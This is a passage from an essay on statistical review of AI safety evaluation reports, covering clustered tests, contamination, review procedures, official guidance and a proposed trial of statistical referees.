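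As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Their uncorrected p-values were roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Chandrahas had to treat the scores as separate samples because the item results were not public, but argues that a paired analysis could only have found fewer non-significant gaps. That is reasonable if the questions are independent, but MMLU groups its questions by subject, and allowing for those clusters could increase the number of non-significant gaps.

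A reviewer of the invented report can't just run the program and copy the answer, because the library's paired tests treat the 200 items as independent and would give a p-value of 0.013. To account for the templates, the reviewer has to supply each item's template label and use a separate function that resamples whole clusters. With only 20 templates, the interval from that function may still be slightly too narrow.

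Arawjo's evalstats takes a similar spreadsheet and is a better choice for small tests or for responses graded by a model. It detects repeated runs and groups models into bands when the data don't show a clear order. If the spreadsheet includes human labels for some of the responses, it also corrects for the grader's errors. It gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which discourages reviewers from drawing strong conclusions from a tiny category.

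Both programs analyse only the scores in the file, so they can't detect unrealistic items, leaked items or a checkpoint that the developer tested but left out.

### Review the plan before the test

Reviewers can easily spot too few items or too many comparisons in a finished report, but by then these errors are hard to fix. In the 2011 trial, the statistician made at least one suggestion about sample size for 92% of the papers. The authors had already collected their data, so the statistician could ask them to explain their sample size but not to change it.

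In the invented report, a reviewer who saw the plan could have asked for 212 templates with one item each, which would have taken almost the same number of attempts. To make that change after the test, the developer would have to write new items, run both models again, and risk losing a favorable result.

Suppose half of all tests have too few items and a reviewer notices the problem 90% of the time. If reading a plan takes 30 minutes and 80% of developers then enlarge the test, each correction takes an average of 83 minutes of reviewer time. If checking the finished report takes 15 minutes but only 10% of developers rerun the test, each correction takes an average of 5.6 hours. These percentages are guesses, but reviewing the plan would still take less time per correction unless developers were at least half as willing to rerun a finished test as to change a plan.

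The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by a group of governments, also puts these decisions early. It recommends considering statistical power when choosing a benchmark, and weighing the number of items and attempts against the budget when designing the test. Evaluators who adjust their prompts or grading rules during the evaluation should record each change, the reason and the effect on the results. A reviewer could use that record to count the variants behind a reported finding.

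### An order of review

If there is a plan, the reviewer should start by reviewing it. For a finished report, the developer should supply the results file. The reviewer should then run the automatic checks on every statistical claim, not just the important ones, because the checks take so little effort.

The next step is a one-page form covering what the reviewer can't learn from the file. Its fields should require numbers and dates instead of ticks, and the reviewer should compare the answers with the report.

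A statistician should then review the claims that a release decision depends on. The statistician can skip the arithmetic and concentrate on questions of judgement, such as what counts as a cluster and whether the conclusion follows from the design. The last step, for important claims that are still in doubt, is to reanalyse the raw responses or write a new test.

Suppose a system card makes 40 statistical claims and five of them affect the release. The automatic checks take 10 hours, at 15 minutes per claim. The form takes one hour in total, and a statistician spends 90 minutes on each of those five claims, so the whole review takes 18.5 hours. This is again an estimate, and it excludes any new tests.

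### The invented report after review

Suppose the developer hands over the results file and fills in the form as follows.

| Question on the form | Developer's answer |
|---|---|
| How many items are there, and from how many templates? | 200 items, 20 templates |
| Which comparison was the main one, and when did you choose it? | Overall failure rate, chosen before the test |
| How many checkpoints, prompts and grader versions did you score on this test? | One of each |
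| How many models did you train by each method? | One |
| When did the items become public, and when did all training end? | Items: March. Model A: January. Model B: September |
| Did the training data include the items or close copies? | Unknown |

The 5-point fall is not significant (p ≈ 0.10) once the reviewer accounts for the templates. The developer chose the overall rate in advance, so it needs no correction for the ten categories. The dates show that only B could have been trained on the test.

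The statistician accepts the templates as the clusters and asks for an upper bound on the severe category that also allows for them. The developer had concluded that the new training method made the model safer. The revised version reads:

> Model B failed on 20 of 200 test items (10%) and model A on 30 (15%). Allowing for shared templates, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 11 points in B's favor to 1 point in A's, so we cannot conclude from this test that B is safer. B had no failures on the 40 items in the severe category, but its failure rate on similar requests could be as high as about 13%. The items were public before B's training ended, and we do not know whether B trained on them. If it did, its failure rate on new requests may be higher than we measured. We trained only one model by the new method, so we cannot say whether the method makes models safer.

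This correction requires no new data. The developer may still have a good case for releasing B, because a release decision often depends on whether the new model is worse rather than better. Contamination aside, the interval rules out a rise of more than about 1 point in the failure rate. If the developer had set a margin of 2 points in advance, it could have claimed that B was not meaningfully worse than A on requests like these.

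Contamination could still affect that claim, so the next step is a fresh test with A as the control. Training more models would help only if the developer wanted to recommend the method.

### Official guidance

A reviewer who asks for these changes can cite official guidance. The main U.S. document is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests. NIST announced the initial draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until March 31.

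NIST does not seem to have published a final version by early December 2026. The international network's guide still linked to the draft in July. NIST's list of the responsible center's updates doesn't include a final version either, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft. In November, the center turned to uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance on a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on a draft about them.

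According to Princeton University's comment on AI 800-2, the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty in their reports, consider publishing item-level results as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. A developer that did all of this would give reviewers most of what they need, but the guidance is voluntary.

Scope is also a problem. The draft focuses on what models can do, although it notes that many of its practices apply to other properties. The international network's guide explicitly excludes most of the tests that produce a failure rate: refusal tests, tests of agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The guide also leaves out the interpretation of results, where the invented report went most wrong.

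The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, applies more broadly. It proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and asks evaluators to disclose how far people checked any automated grading and their own relationship with the developer. It also says how much they disclose should depend on a system's risks and potential impact, which fits with reserving a statistician's review for high-stakes claims.

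The institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. It warns that a second model with 87 correct answers may not be better, because the intervals overlap. The warning is right in this case, since the paired p-value would be 0.125 even if the second model correctly answered every question that the first did and four more. But overlapping intervals alone do not rule out a real difference.

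The guidance is more useful on secrecy. A developer can publish a summary, give sensitive details to governments or other trusted evaluators, and share descriptions of specific weaknesses only with the people who will fix them, so dangerous prompts alone don't justify refusing a statistical review. The institute also recommends keeping a large share of the test items unpublished and suggests that impartial outside organizations hold them.

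### Who can insist on a correction

None of this guidance gives a reviewer the power of a journal editor. The closest thing to a rule is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily. According to the international network, it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A regulator could argue that a contaminated test, or a claim about a method based on one training run, fails that requirement, but the terms are broad enough to leave plenty of room for dispute.

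Large customers have more direct power because they can refuse to buy. NIST lists an agreement for its center to support AI evaluation when the US federal government buys AI systems. A government buyer could require the results file and the corrections in the contract.

Outside evaluators can put pressure on a developer by publishing their own results, even if they have no veto. CAISI, as the NIST center was then called, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, using its own tests alongside the developer's reported results. Anyone can run such tests on a model with public weights, but an evaluator of a closed model usually depends on the developer for access. A developer that dislikes the findings can refuse access next time, so the contract should guarantee the evaluator's right to publish without the developer's approval.

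Readers also need to know how independent the evaluator was. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access, and proposes a standard format for reporting them. A statistical review should include the same details and state whether the referee saw the item results or only the finished report.

Inside a company, the developer has to give the referee the power to block a claim, and it has to do this before it knows the results. It could commit in its safety policy that nobody may cite a claim in a release decision until the referee has closed every serious objection to it. The person who makes the release decision should receive the referee's comments directly, not only the evaluation team's summary.

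The *Annals of Emergency Medicine* had to change its procedures after finding that errors its specialists had flagged still reached print. An opt-in rule helps prevent this with little extra work. A referee who raises a serious objection can choose to see every later version until the authors have dealt with it, and can skip revisions that only needed a label or a missing total. This leaves the referee more time for the reports where a poor correction would do the most damage.

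Referees can also be wrong, so a developer needs a way to disagree with them. A second statistician could settle the dispute, or the developer could publish the referee's objection and its own reply in the system card. Publishing both costs almost nothing and shows readers that a qualified person disputed the claim.

### A trial of statistical referees for safety reports

There seems to be no trial of whether statistical referees improve safety reports, but one would be affordable. With 80% power at the usual threshold, detecting a difference of 0.55 standard deviations takes

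n = 2 × 2.80² / 0.55² ≈ 52

reports in each group. Cobo and colleagues planned their 2011 trial around an effect of the same size and calculated that they needed 50 papers per group.

The main outcome could be how many of the five errors remain in the revised report. If that number had a standard deviation of 1.2, an effect of 0.55 standard deviations would mean about 0.66 fewer errors per report. Raters from outside the team would reanalyse the item results without knowing which reports had gone to a statistician. Their reanalysis would check whether the conclusions were right, which the trials at *Medicina Clínica* did not do.

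All reports would first go through the automatic checks and the form. A random half would then go to a statistical referee, and the other half to a reviewer who knows AI safety but has no special training in statistics. Both halves would get one extra reader, so an extra reader alone couldn't explain any difference between them. At least 15 statisticians should take part so that the result doesn't depend on one person's skill.

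The quick checks would remove some errors before the referees saw the reports, so the referees might have less effect than in a trial without those checks. If their effect were half as large, the trial would need about 207 reports per group. The most important question is whether the headline conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Testing this also takes a larger sample because the answer is only yes or no. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of reports with overstated conclusions takes about 94 reports per group.

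There may not be enough system cards, so the trial would probably have to include research papers and outside evaluators' reports. Some developers would still contribute several reports. If the researchers randomised individual reports, a team could apply what it learned from one review to its next report in the control group, which would hide part of the effect. Assigning all of a developer's reports to the same group at random avoids this but requires more reports. With eight reports per developer and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 1.7, which raises the number of reports needed per group from 52 to about 89.

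A control group also raises an ethical problem, because a developer could release a dangerous model because of an error that a referee would have caught. The 2011 trial suggests a solution: the statistician reviewed every paper, but the journal sent the extra reviews only to authors in the treatment group. Researchers running a safety trial could do the same with reports, measure the outcome on a revised draft, and then send the control group the withheld reviews before any release.

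Reviewing all 104 reports in the smallest version of the trial would take about 120 hours, at 69 minutes per report. If safety reports took three times as long to review, the total would be 360 hours, or 24 hours for each of 15 referees.
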